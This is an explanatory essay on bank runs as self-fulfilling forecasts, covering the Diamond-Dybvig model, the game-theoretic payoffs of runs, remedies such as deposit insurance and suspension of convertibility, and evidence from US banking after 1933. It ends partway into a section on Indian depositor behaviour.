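# Deposit insurance and self-fulfilling forecasts: changing the institution or controlling the prediction

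## What is a bank run, and how can predicting one cause it?

In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once because each fears that the bank will be unable to pay those who come later. Runs are common in severe financial crises. The best-known institution that governments have built to prevent them is deposit insurance, a promise to repay depositors if their bank fails. The United States has had a federal scheme since 1934. Its coverage limit was far lower at first and reached $250,000 per depositor, per bank and ownership category, in 2008.

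A bank run can start when depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail. They withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can make even a bank with good loans and honest managers fail within days. Such a forecast is self-fulfilling because it comes true when people believe it and act on it, and might have been false if nobody had made it. Deposit insurance left everyone free to predict runs but removed most depositors' reason to act on the prediction. This makes it a useful case for anyone who worries about influential forecasts, including those that AI systems make.

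### Why a sound bank can run out of money

A bank promises to return its depositors' money whenever they ask for it, but it lends most of that money to home buyers and businesses for years at a time. These loans are illiquid, meaning the bank gets less for them if it has to sell them or call them in today than if it could wait.

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, explains why this apparent design fault is the service that banks provide. His example has 100 people with one dollar each and a project that turns a dollar into two after two periods, but returns only the original dollar if the investor pulls out after one period. A quarter of the people will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who. If they invested alone, those 25 would get 1 dollar each and the other 75 would get 2. A bank that pools the money can offer 1.28 dollars to anyone who leaves early and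 about 1.81 to anyone who stays. It pays 32 dollars to the 25 who leave early, and the remaining 68 dollars double to 136, which the other 75 people share. Anyone sufficiently risk-averse prefers this arrangement, because they get more if they turn out to need their money early. Ordinary insurance could not provide this, since an insurer cannot check who really needs the money.

A bank pays depositors in full, in the order they ask, until the money is gone. Economists call this the sequential service constraint, after *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983), whose model underlies most later theory of runs. The amount a depositor receives depends on their place in line, not on how many people are behind them. If the bank could count every claim first and then give all depositors the same share, nobody would gain by coming early.

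A solvent bank can still run out of cash. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than it owes, but, as Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* explains, it may still be illiquid, meaning that it cannot turn those assets into cash at once without large losses. In Diamond's example, the bank's whole portfolio would sell for 100 dollars after the first period. If 79 depositors each asked for 1.28 dollars, the bank would owe them 101.12 dollars. It would have nothing left for the other 21, even though its investments were sound and would have doubled in value if everyone else had waited.

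A depositor who hears a doubtful rumour about such a bank has little reason to leave their money there. Biggs (2011) notes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that a depositor who withdraws from a sound bank loses little, while one who stays in a bank that fails may lose everything, and waiting for better information makes the larger loss more likely. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point about the panic of 2008 in a speech that Chicago Booth Review (2015) quotes. He said that a panic may be irrational for the group even though each member has good reason to be among the first to get out.

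### Merton's story of the Last National Bank

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, whose first extended example was a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 and holds a large part of its resources in liquid form. One Wednesday, its president is puzzled to see two dozen workers queuing at the tellers' windows, because they are not normally paid until Saturday. Depositors have come to believe that the bank is insolvent and are queuing to withdraw their money. The queue alarms more depositors, who join it, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent.

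Merton defines the self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially "false definition of the situation" that provokes new behaviour, which then makes the false belief true. He adds that whoever spread the rumour can then cite the bank's closure as proof of having been right all along, and so the prophecy "perpetuates a reign of error". This does not happen in astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

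The requirement that the belief be false to begin with causes trouble in cases where it is hard to say what the facts were before anyone acted on the belief. Biggs replaces it with a counterfactual test: would the outcome have been different if people had believed something else? For Millingville's bank the answer is yes by construction, since Merton stipulates that it would otherwise have survived for many years. (The story is a parable. How many real banks failed in that condition is a question for historians.)

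Biggs also adds the requirement that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening and think their belief merely reflects the facts. This fits Merton's crowd better than it fits a depositor who knows the bank is sound, sees the queue, understands exactly what effect it will have, and joins it. In Diamond's example, a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly could start a run even if many readers knew the story was inaccurate, because they might expect others to act on it. The wider sense of the term, which doesn't require any misunderstanding, is more useful for banks.

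### The run as a game

The knowing depositor's reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the problem into a game that people can play for money in a laboratory. The game leaves out depositors who need cash early, so people withdraw only because of what they expect others to do.

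Suppose that there are 100 depositors with one unit each. All of them decide at the same moment, without talking, whether to withdraw or to wait. Let *e* be the number who withdraw. Each of them gets 1.33 as long as the bank's 100 units suffice, and otherwise an equal share of the 100. Whatever the bank has left then doubles, and those who waited divide it equally:

payoff from withdrawing = the smaller of 1.33 and 100/*e*

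payoff from waiting = 2(100 − 1.33*e*)/(100 − *e*), and never less than 0

| Number who withdraw (*e*) | Payoff from withdrawing | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

(In the first row nobody actually withdraws, and in the last nobody waits. The entries for those choices give what a lone dissenter would get, ignoring the tiny effect of one person on the total.)

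If 50 people withdraw, the bank pays them 1.33 each, or 66.5 in total. The remaining 33.5 grows to 67, so the 50 patient depositors get 1.34 each. If 75 withdraw, the bank pays out 99.75, and the remaining 0.25 grows to 0.5, which leaves 0.02 for each of the other 25. If all 100 withdraw, the bank can't pay everyone 1.33, so each gets 1. With a real queue, the bank would pay roughly the first 75 people in full and the rest almost nothing, which comes to the same average.

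An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by acting differently, given what the others do. "All stay" is an equilibrium because each person gets 2 and would get only 1.33 by withdrawing. "All run" is also an equilibrium, since each person gets 1 and would get nothing by staying while the other 99 withdrew. Every depositor prefers the first equilibrium, but no depositor can end the second by acting alone.

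Between them lies a tipping point, where the two choices pay the same, at *e* = 67/1.33, or a little over 50. Below that number waiting pays better, and above it withdrawing does. The more the bank pays people who withdraw early, the lower the tipping point. Arifovic and colleagues also use a version in which withdrawing pays 1.54, and there the tipping point is 30 percent of the depositors. Paying more than 1 for early withdrawal makes the deposit worth having, but it also exposes the bank to runs. If the bank paid exactly 1, there would be no reason to run, because those who waited would always do better. But as Diamond and Dybvig point out about their own model, the bank would then offer nothing that people could not get by owning the investments themselves.

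### Two forecasts, both accurate

Now suppose that someone whom every depositor trusts announces, before anyone decides, how many people will withdraw. If the forecast is below 50, each depositor sees that waiting pays better, so nobody withdraws. If it is above 50, each sees that withdrawing pays better, so all 100 withdraw. The reaction function gives the number of withdrawals that would follow each possible forecast. In this game, it is flat at 0 below the tipping point and jumps to 100 above it.

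Most announcements turn out wrong. "Twenty people will withdraw" leads to no withdrawals at all, an error that hurts nobody. "Seventy people will withdraw" leads to 100, and the forecaster may well conclude that the mistake lay in not being gloomy enough. Two announcements come out exactly right, "nobody will run" and "everybody will run". Each is a fixed point, a forecast that is correct once announced because the outcome it provokes equals the outcome it states. (There is a third at the tipping point itself. If everyone expects about half to withdraw, the two choices pay the same, and depositors who in effect tossed a coin would bear the forecast out. A small shift of opinion in either direction ends that balance.)

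Diamond notes that leaving a good equilibrium, in which depositors don't run, takes a large change in beliefs, so an unexpected run needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A prominent public forecast can be such a trigger, unlike an opinion that one analyst keeps private.

Economists worried early on that such effects would make public forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate public forecast can still exist. Their argument can be shown on a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The forecast equals the outcome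 along the diagonal. If the reaction function, which gives the outcome each forecast produces, has no jumps, its graph runs from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point comes true.

Their condition, continuity, is sufficient but not necessary. The reaction function in the bank game jumps but still has fixed points. The more serious limit for a bank is that the theorem guarantees at least one accurate forecast but doesn't help choose among them when there are several.

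Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate the difficulty with a smoother curve. In their example a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability *p* that a certain bank will suffer a run, readers take account of it, and the true probability becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 3(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)/2

The last term vanishes at 10, 60 and 90 percent, so a forecast of any of these is correct once published. Any other forecast is wrong once published. For example, publishing 30 percent produces a true risk of about 25 percent, and publishing 70 percent produces about 72. A newspaper that honestly kept correcting its figure to match the resulting risk would settle at 10 percent if it started anywhere below 60, and at 90 if it started anywhere above. Grading the system's forecasts would not help either,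 because the quadratic scoring rule, a standard formula that rewards a forecaster based on the stated probability and the outcome, gives the same expected reward for an accurate 10 percent as for an accurate 90.

Depositors who hear an accurate forecast of a bank run may still cause it, even if they see that it is bad for all of them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the risks of AI systems that make predictions, gives a similar example. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, the shareholders as a group would prefer that it didn't, but each of them does better by selling. In the bank game, too, once depositors believe that everyone will run, each does best by running.

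A forecaster cannot use accuracy to choose between announcing "nobody will run" and "everybody will run", because either forecast would prove correct. Each depositor ends up with 2 after the first announcement and 1 after the second.

There are two ways to keep the bad forecast from coming true. One is to control the forecast by forbidding, delaying, hiding, softening or redesigning it, while leaving people's reasons to react as they are. The other is to remove the bad equilibrium by changing payoffs or rules so that people no longer benefit from acting on a gloomy forecast, and any such forecast is false. Merton credited the legislation that introduced deposit insurance with doing this for millions of depositors.

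## How does deposit insurance stop a predicted run from happening?

Deposit insurance raises what a depositor will get by staying while others withdraw. Once staying pays better than withdrawing, even a depositor who is sure that a run is coming has no reason to join it. Diamond and Dybvig showed this in a model with one bank and riskless investments. They also examined an older remedy, in which the bank stops paying out, and its weaknesses show what insurance adds.

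### The deposit as shared protection

The model generalizes Diamond's example. Everyone invests one unit at date 0, which returns 1 at date 1 or *R* > 1 at date 2. At date 1, a fraction *t* of people turn out to be impatient and must consume at once, while the rest are patient and can wait.

If people could insure each other at date 0 against being impatient, they would choose a payment *c*₁ for the impatient and *c*₂ for the patient that satisfy two conditions:

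*u*′(*c*₁) = *ρRu*′(*c*₂)

*tc*₁ + (1 − *t*)*c*₂/*R* = 1

Here *u*′ is the value of a little more consumption, and *ρ* ≤ 1 is the weight on patient people's utility. Under the first condition, one more unit is worth as much to an impatient person as the *R* units it would grow into are worth to a patient person. The second condition is the budget constraint. If people are risk-averse enough and *ρR* > 1, then 1 < *c*₁ < *c*₂ < *R*. Diamond's example fits this pattern, with *R* = 2 and payments of 1.28 and 1.81.

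Because *c*₂ is larger than *c*₁, a patient person gains nothing by pretending to be impatient, as long as the other patient people wait too. An ordinary deposit can therefore provide this insurance without anyone checking who really needs cash. But a run is worse for everyone than having no bank, because some depositors get 1.28 and others get nothing, whereas anyone investing alone would have been certain of at least 1.

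People will still use such a bank if they think a run is unlikely enough. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that the choice between the two equilibria could depend on almost anything that all depositors observe, such as a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or "a negative government forecast". They give no probability for any of these. (Global-games models, in which depositors have slightly different information about the bank, are an attempt to supply one.) According to a two-part critique from the Cato Institute, this makes the theory untestable because it fits any historical record, since a country without runs can be described as merely lucky. The complaint is fair if the model is meant to explain when runs happen, but it matters less for working out which rules would make a run impossible.

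### Stopping withdrawals

A bank that knows how many people will need cash can prevent runs by itself. In Diamond's example, it would announce that it will pay only the first 25 people who withdraw before date 2. Everyone who waits is then sure to receive 1.81, so patient depositors do better by waiting even if they expect the others to panic. A forecast that everyone will withdraw is therefore false, and the bank never turns away anyone who needs cash.

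The bank could set the limit as high as 56 withdrawals and still leave slightly more than 1.28 for each person who waited. If more people withdrew, those who waited would get less than those who left, and depositors would again have a reason to run.

This remedy, which economists call suspension of convertibility, fails when the bank doesn't know how many people will need cash. If 40 people ask for their money, the bank cannot tell whether all 40 need it or 15 are just frightened. If it stops paying after 25, it may turn away 15 people for whom money at date 2 is worthless.

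Uncertainty also causes a problem that remains even if the bank never suspends payments. The best payment depends on how many people are impatient. With the preferences in Diamond's example, it is 1.28 if 25 people need cash but only about 1.17 if 50 do. The bank has to pay the first people in line before it knows how many need cash. If it pays later arrivals less, people with the same need get different amounts, but if it pays everyone in line the same, the patient depositors bear the whole adjustment. Diamond and Dybvig prove that no contract can avoid both problems while the bank serves people in order.

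Diamond and Dybvig, citing Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's monetary history of the United States, note that people who lived through suspensions disliked them. Dybvig complained in a 2017 interview with Olin Business Magazine that closing the banks for the Great Depression's bank holiday also stopped people who actually needed their money from getting it.

But the model may exaggerate the harm, because the bank in it is the only source of goods, so a depositor it turns away gets none. The Cato Institute critique points out that people can also spend a deposit without cashing it, as long as merchants accept cheques on a bank that has stopped paying out. Private clearinghouses kept processing cheques during suspensions before 1933, but in the 1933 bank holiday the banks closed altogether.

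### Insurance backed by a tax

Diamond and Dybvig's second remedy relies on a government's ability to take money back after counting the withdrawals, which their bank cannot do. The bank promises 1.28 to everyone who asks at date 1. The government then sets a tax based on how many people asked and puts any proceeds not needed for withdrawals back into the bank, so that the bank can leave more of its investments to mature.

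Suppose at most half of the depositors can turn out to be impatient. If 25 people withdraw, each keeps the full 1.28. If 50 withdraw, the tax reduces what each keeps to 1.17, the right amount for that number of withdrawals. If 80 withdraw, some of them must be running, and the tax leaves each with only 1. The bank then has to liquidate just 80 units, and the remaining 20 double, so each of the 20 who waited gets 2.

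With deposit insurance, patient depositors get more by waiting, however many others withdraw, so they don't have to guess what the others believe. The bank can then pay everyone who needs cash without closing.

If the number of impatient people is known in advance, the government never has to levy the tax, because its promise is enough to keep patient depositors from withdrawing early. Diamond and Dybvig say the government provides an institution "to prevent a bad equilibrium rather than a policy to move an existing equilibrium". If the number is uncertain, the government does levy the tax in ordinary times, to adjust payments to the number of withdrawals. They caution that a sufficiently damaging tax could then leave people worse off than without insurance.

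### The 100-depositor game with a guarantee

Real deposit insurance looks simpler to a depositor than this tax scheme, because someone outside the bank promises a fixed amount whatever happens. The game with 100 depositors, in which withdrawing pays 1.33 until the money runs short, shows the effect of this promise. Suppose an outside guarantor tops up the payment of anyone who waits, to 1.2 in one version and to 2 in another.

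| Number who withdraw | Payoff from withdrawing | Payoff from waiting, guarantee of 1.2 | Payoff from waiting, guarantee of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 83 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

With a guarantee of 2, waiting beats withdrawing in every row. The reaction function, which used to jump from 0 to 100 at the tipping point, is now 0 for every forecast. A forecaster may still announce that 100 people will withdraw, and depositors may believe it, but nobody withdraws and the forecast is wrong. "Nobody will run" is the only fixed point left. The bank's own investments earn enough to pay everyone 2, so the guarantor pays nothing.

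A guarantee of 1.2 leaves a second equilibrium, in which 83 people withdraw. They share the bank's 100 units and get 100/83 each, or about 1.205, slightly more than the 1.2 they would get by waiting. If one of the other 17 joined them, each withdrawer would get 100/84, or about 1.19, so those 17 do better by waiting. A forecast of 83 withdrawals can therefore come true. A forecast of 100 would be false here too, since anyone who believed it would expect only 1 from withdrawing, less than the guaranteed 1.2.

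A partial guarantee can thus leave a partial run. What matters is how the guarantee compares with the 1.33 that early leavers collect. Anything above 1.33 would have removed the run entirely, while anything below 1 would have left all 100 people withdrawing. The smaller promise can also turn out to be the more expensive one. After 83 withdrawals the bank has nothing left, and the guarantor owes the remaining 17 people 1.2 each, or 20.4 in total. (This version covers only people who choose to wait. If the 1.2 also went to people who queued and found the money gone, anyone expecting a run would lose nothing by queuing, and everybody would.)

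### What the guarantee depends on

Nobody collects on the full guarantee, but depositors have to believe that they could. The guarantor would owe the most if about 75 of the 100 depositors withdrew anyway. The bank would then be almost empty, and the other 25 would be owed nearly 2 each, or about 50 in total, half of the original deposits. A private insurer would have to hold reserves on that scale to be believed. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a government has a natural advantage because it can tax or, if the guarantee is in money rather than goods, create the money, though this raises prices.

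Shareholders' capital can prevent a run in the same way. The Cato Institute critique describes a result by the economist Kevin Dowd under which shareholders in this game would have to put in 33 units that they will not need early. The bank could then pay all 100 depositors 1.33 each even if they all withdrew at once, so those who waited would have nothing to fear. But more capital lowers the return to shareholders, which makes it harder to attract them.

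Depositors also need to know about the promise before they decide whether to withdraw. An uncertain later rescue does much less, because depositors must forecast the rescue as well as the run. Diamond and Dybvig make this point about central bank lending to troubled banks. If the central bank can choose whom to help, doubts about its willingness can start a run. They cite the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve did little of this lending. They prefer insurance because it is a binding commitment.

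The speed of payment matters for a similar reason. A depositor who must wait months for a guaranteed 2 might prefer 1.33 today, and the full guarantee would then work like a partial one. An impatient depositor in the model has no use for money that arrives after date 1.

The guarantee costs the guarantor nothing only if the bank can pay its debts when nobody runs. Suppose its investments will return 1.1 instead of 2. With a guarantee of 2, all the depositors still stay, so a forecast of a run is still false. But a forecast that the bank cannot pay its debts is still true, because at date 2 it has 110 units and owes 200. The guarantor has to find the other 90.

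Dybvig told Olin Business Magazine that the model's riskless assets are a strength, because they show that a bank can be unstable even when its loans are sound. With riskless assets, the model also leaves out moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss, so Diamond and Dybvig expected that insurance would have to come with regulation.

### Wallace's objection

The tax scheme requires the government to reach early withdrawers before they spend their money, but the model's bank must pay people one at a time because it cannot wait to count all the withdrawals. Wallace (1988), in *Another Attempt to Explain an Illiquid Banking System*, applied this first-come-first-served rule to the government as well as the bank. His earlier working paper, *Communication Barriers in the Diamond-Dybvig Model* (1987), attributes the rule to barriers that keep people from communicating.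 These barriers partly explain why people want assets they can spend at short notice, and they also make the tax scheme unworkable.

McCulloch and Yu (1998), in *Government Deposit Insurance and the Diamond-Dybvig Model*, apply Wallace's camping-trip argument to banking. In their version, people discover one after another during date 1 that they must consume immediately or not at all. By the time the government has counted the withdrawals, the first people in line have already consumed everything they took out, so the government can't tax it.

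McCulloch and Yu then try the opposite assumption. If the government can wait for the count, so can the bank, and in that case the bank doesn't need the government. It can pay each withdrawer 1 at the counter and a bonus once it knows the total. In Diamond's example the bonus would be 0.28 if 25 people withdrew, about 0.17 if 50 did, and nothing if everyone did. This reproduces the payments under the tax scheme exactly. They conclude that on neither assumption does the model show that government insurance can do better than private contracts. (They don't recommend that real banks adopt the bonus, since banks do much else that the model omits.)

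Another response keeps the first-come-first-served rule and looks for a better contract. In Green and Lin's (1996) *Implementing Efficient Allocations in a Model of Financial Intermediation*, the bank adjusts each payment according to what the people ahead in line have said about their needs. The more people have claimed to be impatient, the less the next one gets. In this model, depositors all tell the truth in the only outcome left after ruling out strategies that no sensible depositor would choose, so there is no run and no need for insurance. But the result relies on reasoning backwards from the end of the line, and other economists later constructed examples in which depositors don't know their place in line and runs are possible again.

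*Preventing bank runs* (Andolfatto, Nosal and Sultanum, 2017) briefly gives the most useful reply for actual deposit insurance. It accepts that insurance can rule out runs if the government has resources outside the banking sector. In the original model the government has none, because everyone has put everything into the bank, so the "insurance" can only move money between depositors who leave and depositors who stay. An insurer backed by other taxpayers doesn't have to recover anything from the people who left first. The guarantee in the 100-depositor game has this kind of backing, so Wallace's objection doesn't apply to it. His objection does defeat the stronger claim that a government with no outside money can share risks perfectly when a bank cannot.

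### Rewarding depositors who report a run

Andolfatto and colleagues also propose a way to prevent runs without outside money. Their proposal relies on the fact that depositors in a self-fulfilling run must know it is happening. If the bank could get them to reveal this, it would not have to guess from the number of withdrawals whether people needed the money or were frightened.

In their scheme a depositor who reaches the counter can ask to withdraw, say that they will wait, or report that a run is under way. A report stops all further withdrawals. The person who made it gets nothing at date 1, but at date 2 receives what they would have got by withdrawing, plus a tiny reward. The argument that this prevents runs has two steps:

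1. A patient depositor doesn't mind being paid at date 2, so reporting always beats withdrawing, whatever the others do. No patient depositor withdraws.
2. Everyone can work this out, so nobody has a run to fear. Waiting then pays better than reporting, and patient depositors simply wait.

Adding the scheme to the 100-depositor game shows how the bank could afford this. If 30 people have each taken 1.33 when the next one reports a run, the bank stops paying with 60.1 units left, which double to 120.2. It then pays 1.34 to the person who reported the run, and if the other 69 choose to wait, they get about 1.72 each. Someone who believed a forecast that everybody would withdraw would do best to report a run, and the report would make the forecast false. In equilibrium, nobody withdraws in panic or files a report.

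The second step of the argument requires that reports by others not hurt the people who wait. Andolfatto and colleagues prove that *ρR* > 1, the same condition that Diamond and Dybvig imposed, is enough. The condition isn't strictly necessary. They tried many cases with two or three depositors and found none in which the scheme failed.

It does require the bank or its regulator to carry out the threat, and in the model depositors never report by mistake. In reality one mistaken report could close a healthy bank, which Andolfatto and colleagues acknowledge would be highly undesirable. They suggest a less abrupt version in which depositors can pay a small fee to move their money into an account that has priority if the bank fails. The share of deposits in such accounts would show how many people expected a failure, and the bank would suspend withdrawals if it passed a threshold. There are partial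 precedents from the 19th century, when American clearinghouses investigated rumours about their member banks, and banks that had restricted withdrawals sometimes still paid depositors who could prove a need, such as meeting a payroll.

The scheme is still theoretical. Andolfatto and colleagues conclude from it that if private contracts can prevent self-fulfilling runs, anyone who uses Diamond and Dybvig's model to explain historical runs has to explain why banks at the time did not use such contracts. Part of the reason may be legal, since, according to the Cato Institute critique, governments have often outlawed contracts that let banks suspend payment.

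## Did bank runs end after 1934, and was deposit insurance the reason?

Bank runs became rare in the United States in 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance, and stayed rare for decades. The theory predicts this, but the government also closed thousands of weak banks and put new capital into many others at about the same time, which could also explain the change. Better evidence comes from cases where some depositors had insurance and similar depositors did not.

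### The Banking Act of 1933

About 9,100 American banks suspended operations from 1930 to 1933, and their depositors lost about $1.3 billion. More than 600 banks a year had failed in the 1920s, but these were mostly small rural banks and caused little concern, according to a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Late in 1930, a wave of failures led people across the country to withdraw their deposits in cash. To raise the cash, banks called in loans and sold assets, which pushed down asset prices and weakened other banks. By 4 March 1933 every state had declared a bank holiday, and two days later the new president, Franklin Roosevelt, closed banks nationwide.

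Members of Congress made 150 proposals for deposit insurance between 1886 and 1933, according to the FDIC's fiftieth-anniversary history. Roosevelt told reporters that he opposed making the government liable for the "mistakes and errors of individual banks", according to a Cato Institute essay on the New Deal, and he threatened to veto any bill that did so. But deposit insurance was so popular with voters that Congress insisted, and he signed the Banking Act, which created the FDIC, on 16 June 1933.

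The insurance took effect on 1 January 1934 and covered up to $2,500 per depositor. Congress doubled the limit that July. The Treasury had to make up the difference if the temporary fund ran short, so the insurance was backed by money from outside the banks. Insured banks had to display a sign saying they were insured, so depositors could learn of the protection before they had any reason to run. The first insured bank to fail was the Fondulac State Bank in East Peoria, Illinois, in May 1934. Lydia Lobsiger, the first depositor to collect, received a cheque for $1,250 dated 3 July.

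### Fewer failures and fewer runs

Only nine insured banks failed in 1934. The FDIC paid out $941,000 for them and recovered all but $207,000. Comparing these nine failures with the 9,100 suspensions of the previous four years is misleading. The suspensions include about 4,000 banks for 1933, some of which stayed shut because officials did not license them after the bank holiday. The count of nine also leaves out 52 licensed but uninsured banks that closed in 1934 and more than 900 unlicensed banks that went into receivership or liquidation that year.

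Failures among insured banks then rose for a while, from 26 in 1935 to 68 in 1936 and 76 in 1937, according to Time magazine. The FDIC handled 370 failures from 1934 to 1941, or about 46 a year. From 1943, there were fewer than ten a year for 32 years.

Fewer failures do not necessarily mean fewer runs, because a bank can survive a run, or fail through bad loans without one. The evidence on runs is less exact. According to the FDIC's history, runs were no longer a significant problem by the end of 1934, but still happened occasionally when people doubted a local bank. The history says, based on an interview with a former head of the agency's examinations division, that some of these scares began when examiners stayed at a bank longer than usual, and that depositors' fears were usually mistaken. Deposits also grew by $7.2 billion, or 22 percent, in 1934, recovering about half of the previous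 three years' decline.

Friedman and Schwartz, writing in 1963, thought deposit insurance was the most important structural change in American banking to come out of the 1933 panic, and that no structural change since the aftermath of the Civil War had done more for monetary stability. There had been no banking panic in the three decades since 1933, but insurance was not the only thing that had changed in that time.

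### What else changed

The panic ended before the insurance began. People stopped hoarding cash as the banks reopened in March 1933, three months before Roosevelt signed the Act and nine months before anyone had coverage. A government promise may have helped even then, because the emergency law passed that March in effect guaranteed the deposits of reopened banks for a time, as the Cato Institute points out. Some fear persisted. In May, Representative Henry Steagall, who led the campaign for deposit insurance in the House, still described a public "afraid to deposit their money in the banks".

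By 1934 many of the weakest banks had closed. About 4,000 never reopened, and the others had needed a licence to do so. Late in 1933 the FDIC examined nearly 8,000 state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System that had applied for insurance, and it rejected 12 percent of them. About one insured bank in 1,400 failed in 1934, compared with roughly one in 30 uninsured commercial banks. It is hard to learn much from this comparison because the uninsured group included banks that had failed the FDIC's examination.

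Many of the banks that passed were still weak. The FDIC wanted each bank to have sound capital worth at least 10 percent of its deposits, and 35 percent of the banks it had admitted from this group fell short. By the end of 1934 only 13 percent did, even though the banks had meanwhile written off bad assets equal to a fifth of their capital. Most of the money to replace these losses came from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency founded in 1932. (Its earlier loans had sometimes caused runs, because Congress made it publish the borrowers' names.)

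The economy recovered too, with output growing by about 9.5 percent a year from 1933 to 1937. The bankers who had survived the Depression were cautious. By 1937 cash and government securities made up about 52 percent of bank assets, more than double the share in 1929, so banks as a whole could have repaid over half their deposits without calling in a loan. That would have made runs less likely with or without insurance, so it is harder to credit insurance for the fact that banks came through the sharp recession of 1937 and 1938 without difficulty.

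The FDIC at first claimed little credit for the small number of failures. In its 1934 annual report, it attributed the low number to help from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation and other parts of government, the earlier closure of weak banks, and the improving economy. It warned that the low rate would not last. A later FDIC account mentions the same nine failures when calling insurance "an immediate success". The 1934 explanation fits the timing better.

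But insurance was partly responsible for some of these other changes. The FDIC examined banks and pressed them to raise capital because it would have to pay if they failed. To that extent, the scheme made banks safer even if depositors ignored the guarantee.

### Banks that did without insurance

Canada had no federal deposit insurance until 1967, and according to a Cato Institute essay, no Canadian commercial bank had failed since 1923. Herbert Hoover, Roosevelt's predecessor, later observed that Britain, Canada, Australia and South Africa had avoided serious bank failures in the Depression without a government guarantee, although he thought their economic shocks were as great as America's. The essay adds nine European countries that had neither deposit insurance nor a banking crisis in the 1930s.

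The usual explanation is that a few large banks with many branches are safer than thousands of small ones. The essay cites research by the economic historian Richard Grossman that supports this as a general tendency, though France and Belgium had crises despite having banks with many branches. Most American banks had a single office, and state laws often forbade them to open more. If all of a bank's borrowers grow wheat in the same county, one bad harvest can ruin it, so its depositors have more reason to believe a forecast that it will fail. Reformers in 1933 saw branches and insurance as rival remedies, and Steagall said his bill was meant to preserve small independent banks.

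Canada's experience shows that a banking system can be stable without insurance, and suggests that allowing more branches might have stabilized banking in the United States. It is weaker evidence about what insurance did for the American banks that existed in 1934. Canada also didn't have to win back depositors who had just lived through thousands of bank failures.

Some American banks had also largely escaped runs without insurance. Mutual savings banks could legally restrict withdrawals, a form of suspension of convertibility, and many doubted they needed a guarantee. Only 36 percent joined the federal scheme at the start, and most of those left after six months.

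### The state guaranty schemes

Eight states, most of them on the agricultural frontier, set up their own deposit insurance between 1908 and 1917, and all of them had given it up by 1930. They funded it with small assessments on the banks they had chartered. Nationally chartered banks could not join, even those in the same towns.

Chung and Richardson (2006), in *Deposit Insurance Altered the Composition of Bank Suspensions during the 1920s*, used these state schemes to study how insurance affected runs. Their data came from the Federal Reserve, which had set out in 1930 to find the cause of every bank suspension since 1921, with help from state regulators and, where possible, the examiners who had handled each case. Chung and Richardson sorted the causes into runs, mismanagement and everything else, such as crop failures. When a suspension had several causes, they divided it among those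 causes, giving a primary cause four times the weight of a secondary one. They then compared states with and without insurance, allowing for crop prices, drought and the failure rate of national banks in each state.

| 1921–1929 | States without insurance | Insured states, ordinary years | Insured states, year before the scheme ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of suspensions due to runs | 9.1% | 5.0% | 8.9% |
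| Share of suspensions due to mismanagement | 43.9% | 46.7% | 33.9% |
| State banks suspending per year | 3.8% | 4.6% | 11.2% |

(Each figure is an average over several versions of their statistical model.)

In ordinary years, the share of suspensions due to runs was about 45 percent lower in states with insurance. The share due to mismanagement was about 3 percentage points higher, which suggests that insurance also encouraged risk-taking. These effects roughly cancelled out, and Chung and Richardson found no statistically significant difference in overall suspension rates between states with and without insurance.

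In the year before a state abandoned its scheme, the protection against runs disappeared. Runs closed about 10 in every thousand banks that year, compared with 3 or 4 in states without insurance (the shares in the table multiplied by the suspension rates). Crop prices and land values were falling, and courts had weakened the schemes' legal basis. Chung and Richardson also mention anecdotal evidence that depositors expected the insurance to collapse and rushed to get their money out first. A forecast that the insurer will fail can be self-fulfilling too, because it provokes withdrawals that cause bank failures the insurer has to pay for.

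The federal scheme might have had the same problem. Time estimated that the FDIC had or could raise at most $1.25 billion to protect about $20 billion of deposits, and doubted that this would be enough in a crisis like 1933. But the state funds depended on assessments from banks that often relied on the same few crops, whereas the FDIC collected from banks across the country. From 1935 it could also borrow from the Treasury, though it never did.

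The 45 percent estimate relies on officials' opinions about why each bank closed, and it counts as runs some cases where large depositors had quietly moved their money weeks before any queue formed. It also comes from the 1920s, before the nationwide panics. Chung and Richardson found that runs were a minor cause of failure in that period, and that mismanagement closed about six banks for every one closed by a run.

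### What individual depositors did

Bank records can show more directly whether insured depositors behave differently. On 13 March 2001, the largest cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat failed after lending heavily to stockbrokers. Depositors then ran on a smaller cooperative bank in the same city, although it had no exposure to the stock market and almost none to the failed bank. Iyer and Puri (2012) studied the smaller bank's record of every transaction in *Understanding Bank Runs*. India insured deposits up to 100,000 rupees, about $2,500 at the time.

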